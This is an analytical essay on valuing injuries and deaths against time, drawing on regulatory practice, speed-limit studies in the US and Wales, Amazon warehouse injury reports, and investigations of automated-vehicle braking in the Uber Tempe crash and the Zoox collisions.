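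The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, has not set a ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. Its guidance refers to factors from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, which were up to 3 for workers and, for the public, about 2 where risks are low and 10 where they are high. A factor of 10 applied to the American figures would raise the weight on a death from 72 to about 717 years of delay.

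The regulator also treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally intolerable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The British system combines a cap on risk, a finite weight that the employer must multiply, and a level of risk below which regulators usually ask for little more.

Some economists object to the multiplier, arguing that if the value of preventing a death already reflects what people would pay, then spending ten times as much in one place takes money from precautions that would save more lives elsewhere. Defenders answer that the employer profits from creating the risk and should bear the burden of proof. A multiplier also leaves a margin in case the employer has underestimated the risk, as a warehouse operator easily could with a new robot.

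The European Commission challenged the British rule as too lenient, arguing that European law made employers responsible for safety with only narrow exceptions. The Court of Justice dismissed its case in 2007.

### Sweden and Germany refuse some trade-offs

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured in road traffic. Claes Tingvall and Narelle Haworth explained the policy in *Vision Zero* (1999), where they argued that planners should not trade life and health for other benefits of the road system, such as mobility, but should limit mobility to what a road can safely provide.

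In practice, this means designing for crashes that the human body can survive. Tingvall and Haworth proposed a maximum of 30 km/h where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 km/h where they can hit each other from the side, and 70 km/h where they can collide head-on. Faster travel requires barriers or separate lanes. Like the contact limits for industrial robots, these limits restrict how hard a collision can be and don't put a price on injury. A car at 30 km/h can still kill a pedestrian, particularly an elderly one.

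Rune Elvik argued in 1999 that pursuing zero road deaths at any cost could increase deaths overall, because the spending would leave people poorer and poorer people tend to die younger. Karin Edvardsson Björnberg, Sven Ove Hansson and Holger Rosencrantz argued in 2007 that the goal is rational even if Sweden never reaches it, because it gives planners a direction and a way to measure progress. Swedish transport planners still use a money value for preventing deaths when they compare projects.

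Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which the transport ministry set up, published 20 rules in 2017. The rules put the protection of people ahead of all considerations of usefulness, and they require a car to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. When an accident is unavoidable, they forbid choosing between people by age, sex or physical or mental condition.

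These rules come close to lexical priority, but the commission did not require cars to be free of risk. It would license automated driving that was expected to do less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. Christoph Luetge, one of its members, has defended the code as guidance that engineers can apply. The code gives clear instructions to sacrifice a fence to save a pedestrian, but no figure for how much a car should slow down when a pedestrian might be present. The commission also could not fully agree on how to treat the number of victims. It forbade setting one victim off against another, but wrote that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

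### What the EPA decided in 2026

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has stopped putting a money value on some health benefits. In January 2026, it published a rule on gas turbines used in power stations, which took effect on March 16 (EPA, *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines*, 2026). The accompanying analysis gave no money value for the health effects of fine particles and ozone, two pollutants linked to early death.

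The EPA plans to keep estimating emissions but leave out the money values until it has enough confidence in its models, according to Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. Its spokespeople insist that it still considers effects on health, and some headlines overstated the change by describing it as a decision to give human life no value. *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, by the law firm Taft, reports that the agency left the values out because putting a money value on saved lives and better health can give a "false sense of precision". The formal economic analysis therefore covered only compliance costs and savings.

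The health benefits left uncounted can be very large. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) reports that, under President Biden, the agency expected tighter limits on fine particles to prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and to bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* still puts a dollar value on such effects, and estimates that repealing federal standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion to the benefits lost.

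Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer at New York University, told KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that officials can more easily ignore benefits that have no price when the costs are priced. In The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026), the EPA replied that the Biden administration had also left many pollutants unpriced. Jeff Holmstead, who ran the agency's air office under President George W. Bush, says in Bracewell (2026) that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that no enforceable rule specifies how.

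Uncertainty about a benefit is a weak reason not to price it. Joseph Goffman, who held the same post under Biden, told Hirji that the agency could give a range, as it had done before. The FAA gives a range for the VSL. Officials can still take deaths into account when an analysis doesn't price them, but for a machine that adds up costs, leaving injury out has the same effect as setting H to zero.

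### Answers that hardly change with the size of the risk

Surveys can ask about risks that wages do not cover, including those to pedestrians. For very small risks, people should be willing to pay about twice as much for twice the reduction, since neither payment makes much difference to their wealth. James Hammitt and John Graham tested this in *Willingness to Pay for Health Protection* (1999) by reviewing 25 earlier studies and running new surveys. The amounts people said they would pay rose much less than in proportion to the reduction in risk.

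The VSL then depends on the size of the risk reduction the researcher asks about. If someone offers $500 to lower their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, the implied VSL is $5 million, or about 229,000 hours of travel. If they offer the same $500 for a reduction of 3 in 10,000, the VSL is $1.7 million, or about 76,000 hours.

Jane Beattie and her co-authors found the same problem in 1998, when they interviewed people in Britain about road safety. Many offered the same or nearly the same amount for programmes of very different sizes. Their explanations suggest that they thought of safety as a good thing and named a sum they could comfortably spare, so their answers depended more on their spare cash than on the number of deaths the programme would prevent.

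Visual aids can improve survey answers. In 2001, Phaedra Corso, Hammitt and Graham showed some respondents the risk as marked dots in a field of 25,000. These respondents' answers came much closer to proportionality than the answers of people who saw no picture.

Trevor Carthy and colleagues on the British team tested a way round the problem on 167 people in 1999. They first asked what people would pay to avoid a minor injury that was certain to happen, and then what risk of death they would accept from a treatment to avoid it. In a simplified version, someone who would pay £150 or accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death to avoid the injury values preventing a death at £1.5 million.

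The second answer is the kind of indifference point that the continuity axiom requires. With this method, people don't have to put a money value on tiny risks, but any error in their answer carries directly into the result. If the same person would accept only a 1 in 100,000 risk, the value rises to £15 million, and few people have a clear sense of the difference between those two risks.

### People who refuse to trade at all

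Some people won't name a price because they find the question offensive. Philip Tetlock calls an exchange between something sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money, a taboo trade-off. In a study from 2000, he and his colleagues described a hospital manager who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. Participants thought badly of a manager who kept the money. They also thought worse of one who saved the boy after long reflection than of one who saved him at once. When the choice was between two children, long reflection improved their opinion of the manager.

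Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied a similar attitude in *Protected Values* (1997). People with a protected value say that no benefit would justify giving it up. They also tend to care little about quantity, so a small violation seems as wrong as a large one. A car that followed such answers literally would treat one injury and a hundred injuries as equally bad.

These refusals may be less firm than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner found in 2000 that people often dropped them after trying to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or improbable and the benefit large. This result, which continuity predicts, suggests that many people who say "never" are thinking of certain harm. They might still disapprove of a company that calculated the exchange in advance.

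Kip Viscusi tested how people react to such calculations by asking almost 500 adults to act as jurors in accident cases against companies. The jurors punished companies more severely for having compared the cost of a safety improvement with the value of the lives it would save. Using a higher value per life tended to increase the damages. An engineer who writes down an H of 2.26 billion seconds might therefore face a larger award than one who never writes down a number, even if the first engineer's car is safer.

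### The cost of a year of life

In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs and her co-authors collected cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion for each year of life saved. If governments placed one consistent value on life, the last dollar spent on safety would save about the same amount of life everywhere.

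| Type of intervention | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Preventing injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All interventions | $42,000 |

The median for toxic substances is almost 150 times that for medical care. Tengs and Graham followed this up in 1996 with a study of 185 interventions that cost Americans $21.4 billion a year and prevented about 56,700 deaths. They calculated that spending the same money where it did the most good could prevent about 60,200 more.

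Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman criticised this use of the data because many of the expensive environmental measures had never come into force. An agency does not waste money by rejecting a measure that would cost billions per life-year. The estimates also leave out benefits other than longer life, such as preventing illness or protecting wildlife. These objections weaken the claim about lives lost to waste, but they do less to explain why the measures governments did adopt differed so widely in cost. A company that wants to match H to "what society spends on safety" would still have to choose which spending to match.

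### How safe automated vehicles must be

The German commission asked for automated cars to do less harm than human drivers, but the public seems to want considerably more. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu surveyed 499 people. Some judged risks from self-driving vehicles and others judged the same risks from human drivers. The researchers compared the answers and concluded that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of its current level.

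Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) offer one explanation. Most people think they drive better than average, so a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver seems more dangerous to them than driving themselves. Not all of them can be right, but the belief still affects whether they would buy or ride in such a car.

Demanding a high level of safety before automated cars are introduced can also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves at RAND, a research organisation, compared introducing the cars when they are 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the futures they modelled, the earlier introduction saved more lives, partly because the cars would keep improving.

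Asking people how safe a car must be doesn't reveal H, because they can demand more safety without giving anything up. If more safety meant a slower trip, they would have to give up time. On the 100-metre street, where the risk grows with the square of the car's speed, a car at 10 metres per second has a 1 in 10 million chance of injuring someone. Making it four times as safe means halving its speed, which adds 10 seconds. Someone who accepts this is giving up at least 133 million seconds per injury prevented. Making it a hundred times as safe means slowing to 1 metre per second, which is below walking pace and adds 90 seconds.

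Choice experiments make people trade safety against money and time. Luis Rizzi and Juan de Dios Ortúzar (2003) asked drivers in Chile to choose between routes that differed in toll, travel time and the number of fatal crashes each year. If drivers are indifferent between two routes with the same toll, one slower but with fewer crashes, then the total extra time divided by the number of crashes avoided gives the weight of a fatal crash in travel time, without converting either to money. The same questions would work for an automated taxi that offered a slower and a faster setting.

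Some respondents in experiments like this choose the safer route every time, however long it takes. They may give safety absolute priority, or may find it easier to look at one number than three. Leaving these people out lowers the estimated H. But if researchers keep them in, the longest delay in the questionnaire limits how high their H can appear, since someone who accepts an extra 20 minutes every time might have refused 25.

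## What happened on roads and in warehouses when speed changed

When a government changes a speed limit, people gain or lose time and the number of people hurt changes. Researchers can count both, whereas the delays and injuries in a choice experiment are hypothetical. Dividing the hours gained or lost by the change in deaths or injuries gives the hours traded for each death or injury, in the same unit as H.

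### American states that raised their limits

In 1974, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph to save fuel. In 1987, it let states raise the limit to 65 mph on rural interstate highways, but not on urban interstates or other main roads. Forty states did so immediately. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) used the change to estimate how much time drivers gained for each additional death, which is the trade Norcross had in mind.

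Drivers slow down in bad weather and around roadworks, so traffic is often slowest where driving is most dangerous, and comparing fast roads with slow ones would not have shown the effect of speed. In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone found almost no relationship between speed and deaths when they compared the two directly. They therefore looked only at changes that followed the new limit. They had usable data for 21 of the states that raised the limit and seven that kept it at 55 mph. Within each state, they also compared rural interstates with urban interstates and rural main roads, where the limit could not change.

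On the roads with the higher limit, average speed rose by about 2.5 mph, or 4%, and the death rate rose by about 35%. Ashenfelter told The Daily Princetonian that drivers saved 45 million hours and 360 people died (*Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life*, 2002). That is 125,000 hours saved per life lost, or about 14 years (450 million seconds). The official American values for death and travel time imply 628,000 hours per life, five times as much.

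At the average wage, 125,000 hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. An earlier version of the paper (2002) reports a sampling error of about a third of that. Ashenfelter and Greenstone treat the figure as an upper bound on the VSL in these states. A state that accepts one more death to save 125,000 hours must value preventing that death at 125,000 hours or less, but it would have made the same choice if its true value were 50,000 hours or 1,000. A state that expected these results and kept 55 mph must have put a weight of at least 125,000 hours on preventing a death.

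The legislatures chose this trade, apparently without stating beforehand how many hours they would accept for a death. The people who died were road users, and not all of them had wanted to drive faster. Ashenfelter and Greenstone can treat the result as the public's valuation only by assuming that legislators knew what the higher limit would do and voted as a typical driver would have wanted. They point out that the National Research Council had published a widely read report on the effects of speed limits in 1984, and that none of the states later reversed its decision. Both facts fit their assumptions, though a state might also keep a limit because nobody wants to debate it again.

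The estimates for individual states are much less reliable than the average. They range from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance alone could explain the whole spread. Only three of the 21 estimates are statistically significant, and they average $2.31 million, compared with $1.14 million for all 21. If journals had published only the significant results, a designer who took H from the published studies would have set it about twice as high.

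### Counting more of the harm

Faster traffic increases pollution as well as deaths. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, studied California, Oregon and Washington using hourly speed measurements, records of all highway accidents and daily pollution readings. Raising a limit by 10 mph made traffic 3 to 4 mph faster. Accidents rose by 9–15% and fatal accidents by 34–60%. Carbon monoxide near the roads rose by 14–24%, and in California the risk of losing a pregnancy in its last three months rose by about 9% among women living nearby.

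He then asked how low the VSL would have to be for the higher limit to be worthwhile. The table gives his answers for the 1987 change in Oregon and Washington, in 2006 dollars. The last column shows each answer divided by $15.37, the after-tax hourly wage he used to value time.

| Harms counted | Highest VSL at which 65 mph was worthwhile | Hours per death |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | $5.08 million | 331,000 |
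| Also non-fatal accidents | $3.70 million | 241,000 |
| Also fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million | 181,000 |
| Also harm to infants and unborn children | $1.96 million | 128,000 |
| Also harm to adults' health | $0.87 million | 57,000 |

The figure falls because the same hours saved have to offset more and more harm, leaving fewer hours to set against each death. At the $7.4 million that the EPA then used, the higher limit's costs exceeded its benefits even counting only fatal accidents. With everything included, they were 3.5 times as large.

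The last two rows are the least certain. The estimate for lost pregnancies depends on how far from the road van Benthem assumes the pollution spreads, and he took the effects on adults from other studies. Without the effects on adults, the costs were still 2.2 times the benefits. The result depends just as much on the value of time. When he used the transport department's lower values for personal travel and counted all the harms, the highest acceptable VSL fell from $870,000 to $80,000.

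The figure in the first row is higher than Ashenfelter and Greenstone's 125,000 hours partly because they counted vehicle-hours, while van Benthem counted the time of everyone in the vehicle. Their figure becomes about 212,000 hours when multiplied by 1.7, the average number of people per vehicle that he used.

Van Benthem concludes that the best limit was slightly below 55 mph. Slowing down further would have saved little fuel and prevented little pollution. Cars have since become cleaner, so he expects that raising the limit from 55 to 65 mph would do less damage to health today.

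A driver who counted only their own risks and fuel would gain from going faster if they valued their life at $6.02 million or less. Many drivers could therefore reasonably want the higher limit even though it did more harm than good overall, because other road users and people living near the motorway bore much of the harm.

### Wales chose longer journeys

Wales made the opposite trade on 17 September 2023, when its government lowered the default limit on streets with regular lighting from 30 to 20 mph. The *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022) forecast that the average speed on these roads, including time spent at junctions and in queues, would fall from 22.2 to 19.5 mph. Vehicles would spend 22 million more hours on the road in the first year, or slightly less than an extra minute per trip. In return, the memorandum forecast an average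 of nine fewer deaths, 98 fewer serious injuries and 219 fewer slight injuries a year over 30 years.

British appraisals count a serious injury as about 11% of a death and a slight one as about 0.9%. With those weights, the injuries and deaths are equivalent to about 22 deaths a year, so Wales would give up about a million hours for each equivalent death. That is eight times the hours the American states gained per death. The real gap is wider because the American figure leaves out injuries.

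Over 30 years, officials valued the lost time at £6.4 billion, the safety benefits at £1.4 billion and the extra walking and cycling at £0.5 billion, a net loss of about £4.5 billion. Safety alone would justify the lost time only if preventing a casualty were worth about 4.6 times the standard British values. The estimates are rough, ranging from £2.7 billion to £8.9 billion for the time and from £0.5 billion to £2.5 billion for safety.

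Welsh ministers went ahead with the policy. Draft Welsh guidance told officials to present journey times separately so that ministers could decide how much they mattered. With journey times excluded, the policy showed a gain of £1.9 billion. The government therefore published both the longer journey times and the benefits before it chose, but it didn't state how much weight it gave one against the other. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, described the choice as a minute per journey in exchange for ten lives a year, and told Highways Magazine that "it doesn't seem an unfair bargain".

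Whether it was worthwhile depends largely on whether short delays add up. About 74% of the forecast lost time came from trips delayed by less than two minutes. The memorandum mentions research in which people put little or no value on savings of under five minutes, but standard practice values every minute equally. If ministers had ignored delays of less than two minutes, the loss of £4.5 billion would have become a gain of about £0.2 billion. But as with USDOT's railway crossing, the same people face the delays every day, and the forecast total is nearly seven hours a year per resident.

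### What has happened in Wales since

Between April and June 2026, police in Wales recorded 378 casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads, down 35% from 584 in the same months of 2023, according to Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales' 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026). The official statistics combine the two limits because most 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads. They come with warnings that the latest figures are provisional, that quarterly numbers fluctuate, and that casualties had already been falling for a decade.

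Browning (2026) reports in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads* that Lee Waters, the minister who introduced the policy, wants people to compare these roads with those whose limits did not fall. Casualties on all Welsh roads fell by 25% over the same period, to 856, which implies a fall of about 14% on roads with other limits. If casualties on 20 and 30 mph roads had fallen by the same 14%, there would have been about 500 in the quarter instead of 378. That difference of roughly 120 is larger than the quarterly reduction of about 80 implied by the official forecast. One quarter is weak evidence, and some drivers may have switched to other roads, but the long-term decline in casualties alone doesn't explain the change.

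The political dispute has mainly been about deaths. In 2025, 91 people died on Welsh roads, seven more than in 2024, and members of Reform UK cited the rise as proof that the policy had failed. Price (2026) reports in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* that the increase happened on 60 and 70 mph roads. Rod King, who campaigns for 20 mph limits, told her that deaths on 20 and 30 mph roads were the same as in 2024 and lower than in 2022 and 2023. Deaths and serious injuries together were higher than in 2024 but lower than before the change.

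Annual deaths are too few to show quickly whether the limit saves lives. The 30 mph roads averaged 28 deaths a year from 2015 to 2019, and chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about five. Even if the limit prevents nine deaths a year, one year with unusually many deaths could hide much of the benefit.

Drivers and passengers benefited most. Nation.Cymru's *Biggest fall in road casualties among drivers and passengers after Wales's 20mph switch* (2026) reports that about 400 fewer of them were killed or injured on these roads in 2024–25 than in 2022–23. So in Wales, many of the people who lose time also become safer, unlike the pedestrians in the divided city described earlier.

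The time cost seems somewhat lower than officials forecast when they assumed that traffic with a clear road ahead would slow by 5 mph. Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* found that mean speed had dropped by 4.3 mph by April 2024, and Meddah (2026), in *The 20mph verdict*, gives a later figure of about 3.8 mph on main through roads. In the government's formula, a drop of 3.8 mph adds about 16 seconds per mile instead of 22, or roughly 16 million hours a year. This estimate is based on speeds, and actual delays vary a lot between routes. Before the change, modelling of four routes gave increases in journey time of 0.3% to 6.7%, while an analysis of three bus routes gave 5% to 12%.

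Many people still think the 20 mph limit slows journeys too much. About 470,000 people signed a petition against it, the most for any petition in the history of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Councils have since returned some roads to 30 mph. In 2026, the Senedd voted 51 to 37 against a Reform motion to scrap the default limit, as Groves reports in *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*.

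### The pace of work in Amazon's warehouses

In a warehouse, managers set the pace, workers suffer the injuries, and customers and shareholders get much of the benefit. In December 2024, Democratic staff of the US Senate committee on health and labour, then chaired by Bernie Sanders, published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, an investigation of Amazon. The staff found at least two internal Amazon studies that linked the speed of work to injuries, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*.

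One of these studies, Project Soteria, recommended that Amazon stop disciplining workers who missed speed targets and give them more time off. The other, Project Elderwand, found that back injuries became more likely as workers picked more items, and proposed limiting repeated movements in a shift. The Senate staff concluded that Amazon's leaders rejected many such proposals because they feared losing productivity. They also concluded that the company accepted injuries as "the cost of doing business" (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Ignored Its Own Worker Safety Studies, Senate Report Says*, 2024).

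Amazon rejects this account. It argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its warehouses became faster and more productive, and it says they did not. It also says that a second internal team reviewed the Soteria findings and judged them invalid.

Amazon's argument from the overall trend is weak. Better equipment or training could have reduced injuries by more than a faster pace increased them, just as careful driving in bad weather hid the effect of speed on American roads. Senate staff calculated that Amazon's warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, according to Axios in *Amazon manipulates worker injury data, Senate panel's probe alleges* (2024). This comparison has a similar weakness, because Amazon's warehouses may differ from others in the kind of work they do and how carefully they record injuries, as well as in pace. A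 better test would change the quota in some warehouses and compare them with similar ones that kept theirs.

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) found that American areas that adopted more industrial robots had fewer injuries at work. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, found that Amazon warehouses with robots had about 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more minor ones. Robots can take over heavy work while leaving people with faster, more repetitive tasks. In a warehouse that started with equal numbers of severe and minor injuries, these changes would reduce total harm only if a severe injury counted for more than about 1.9 minor ones.

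Some American legislators want to limit the pace of work directly instead of asking companies to weigh injuries properly. Senator Markey's office (2024) describes a bill that would ban work quotas that lead to high injury rates and would require companies to disclose their quotas.

### Why an inferred weight may belong to nobody

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Amazon's leaders wrote down how much output an injury was worth. We could try to infer it from what they rejected. Suppose a slower pace would require 100,000 more working hours a year. If managers rejected it while expecting it to prevent 50 injuries, they valued preventing an injury at less than 2,000 hours, a figure close to the official American weight for a minor injury. If they believed the critics of the internal studies and expected it to prevent only five, their weight could have been anything up to 20,000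 hours. The choice depends on H multiplied by the number of injuries they expected to prevent, so we can't work out H without knowing that number.

This is also a problem for the lowest figures in van Benthem's table. He notes that official documents from 1987 hardly mentioned non-fatal accidents or pollution, and that most of the research linking traffic pollution to illness came later. Legislators who did not know about these effects could not have weighed them, so we can use a figure of 57,000 hours per death to judge whether the higher limit was a good decision, but not to infer how much they valued a life.

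People also change speeds for reasons other than safety. Congress set the 55 mph limit in 1974 to save oil, so a weight on injury inferred from the longer journeys would be meaningless. Welsh ministers wanted more walking and cycling as well as fewer casualties. Their choice implies a weight of at least a million hours per death only if safety was their sole reason and they thought every lost second mattered.

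The weight inferred from a group's decision may not match that of any of its members. Suppose three legislators would accept one more death to save at least 50,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours. If a higher speed limit saves 125,000 hours per additional death, the first two outvote the third. An observer would conclude that the legislature's weight was at most 125,000 hours, although the members' average is about 383,000. Measured support also depends on who is asked. In a representative survey of 1,000 Welsh adults in 2020, 81% supported a 20 mph limit, but 53% of the 6,018 people who answered the government's consultation the following year opposed it.

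A series of decisions can show whether a council weighs safety consistently. Welsh councils have been choosing road by road which limits to restore to 30 mph, and on the island of Ynys Môn the council considered 25 proposals and approved 22. If a council keeps 20 mph on a road where the lower limit adds 100,000 hours of travel time for each casualty prevented, its weight on a casualty must be at least 100,000 hours. If it restores 30 mph on another road where the lower limit adds only 50,000 hours per casualty prevented, its weight must be 50,000 or less. No single H fits both decisions, so a machine could not learn a consistent safety weight from that council's record.

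## Investigations of automated vehicles that braked too little or too much

Like the Welsh councils, engineers who build automated cars can trade safety against speed without writing down a weight on injury. They choose what confidence level the software must reach before braking, how hard it may brake, and how long it should first check for a mistake. A car that brakes too easily stops for nothing and may get hit from behind, while one that doesn't brake easily enough may hit someone in front. The public rarely learns about these settings until someone gets hurt and a government agency investigates.

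### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the impact from the car's records. The table summarises the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

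| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 45 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
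| 1.5 | 43.8 | It saw an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It saw a bicycle directly in its path, too close to steer around, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The wait ended, and the car sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her when she was about 107 metres away, early enough for the car to stop by braking at roughly a quarter of the maximum that Uber allowed. But whenever the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them stationary. The software could predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

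A larger safety weight would not have helped at this stage, because until the last 1.2 seconds the software in effect treated the chance of injury as zero.

### The one-second wait

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the car held off braking for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check that the danger was real and look for another path. It also gave the operator time to take over, although the car did not alert her when the second began.

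After the wait, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those two limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

Uber told investigators that it added the wait because it worried that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause might be technically reasonable, since a system in development will make mistakes. It criticised Uber for combining the pause with a choice not to brake when braking would only soften the impact. That choice is much harder to defend than the pause, because by the time it applied, the software had already spent a second checking the danger, and a pedestrian is far more likely to survive a slower impact.

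The car travelled about 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. We roughly estimate that if it had started braking at once, with the force building up as fast as Uber's limit allowed, it would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised that limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. By the same estimate, immediate braking under the new limit would have reduced the car's impact speed to 20 to 25 mph and its energy to about a third of what it actually was. The limit therefore mattered at least as much as the delay before braking, although neither looks like a decision about the value of a life.

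### Relying on the operator

Uber's design made sense only if the operator was watching the road. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and while the car was moving on public roads, she was looking down towards the centre console 34% of the time. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, among other factors.

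Uber had made another trade between safety and output a few months earlier. Its test cars had carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, it gave both jobs to one person, which let it put more test cars on the road. Uber argued that a new tablet had made the recording simple enough for one person to do both jobs.

It had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the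 crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo of the same model either missed it or slowed down considerably.

Uber later removed the wait, let the car brake hard to soften a collision, and kept Volvo's system switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so this doesn't show that the wait was unnecessary at 45 mph on ordinary city roads.

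### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate sensor raises mostly false alarms if real obstacles are rare. Suppose an obstacle is in the car's path in 1 of every 100,000 decisions. Suppose also that the sensor detects 99% of real obstacles and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of decisions when the path is clear. The table shows what happens over 100 million decisions.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
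|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the path | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Path clear | 99,999 | 99,899,001 | 99,999,000 |

Only 990 of the 100,989 alarms, slightly under 1%, are real. If the car makes ten decisions a second, it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about a hundredth of its present level.

If the only downside of braking is a ten-second delay, the car should brake at every alarm as long as H is above about 1,000 seconds. Even the H of 10,000 seconds that made a car drive recklessly at the pedestrian crossing is ten times that threshold. Raising H further doesn't change how often the car brakes or make the alarms more accurate.

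This calculation leaves out the people whom braking can hurt, such as a passenger who gets whiplash or a motorcyclist who hits the back of the car. Suppose that every real alarm would lead to a collision without braking, and that braking always prevents it. If we ignore delay and use the official US injury weights, we can work out how dangerous a hard stop would have to be to do more harm than good.

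| Harm that braking prevents if the alarm is real | Harm that a hard stop may cause | Chance of that harm per stop at which braking stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Minor injury | None, even if every stop causes one |
| Death | Moderate injury | 21% |
| Death | Serious injury | 9% |
| Serious injury | Minor injury | 34% |
| Serious injury | Moderate injury | 2% |
| Minor injury | Minor injury | 1% |

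If the alarm indicates that the car is about to kill a pedestrian, the car should almost always brake, even though 99 alarms in 100 are false. If it indicates a gentle bump and a motorcycle is following closely, the car should probably not brake hard. A single penalty for driving into things cannot distinguish these cases. The designers also need a penalty for injuries caused by braking, and the car has to estimate who is behind it. The team that designed the aircraft collision-avoidance system had a similar reason to penalize every alert.

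A second check can help more than changing the weights. If the sensor took a second, independent and equally accurate reading, and the car braked only when both readings raised an alarm, false alarms would fall from 99,999 to about 100. Missed obstacles would rise from 10 to about 20, and about 91% of the remaining alarms would be real.

This is the best argument for a wait like Uber's, but real readings are not independent. Whatever causes one false reading will often cause another a moment later. The car also keeps moving during the wait, and at 43 mph it covers 19 metres in a second. A better compromise would be to brake moderately during the check. One second of braking at 3 metres per second squared slows the car by about 7 mph, and is less likely than an emergency stop to hurt anyone if the alarm is false.

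### Zoox cars that braked too hard

In April 2024, two motorcyclists ran into the back of test cars belonging to Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company. Zoox described both collisions to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. In Las Vegas, a car braked harder than necessary for a cyclist beside it while a motorcyclist behind it was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes came up quickly behind another car. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the car.

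In the Las Vegas case, the software stopped the car for a cyclist who did not need protection, and the stop endangered a motorcyclist. A reward function that penalised the car only for driving into people would have counted this stop as a success with a slight delay.

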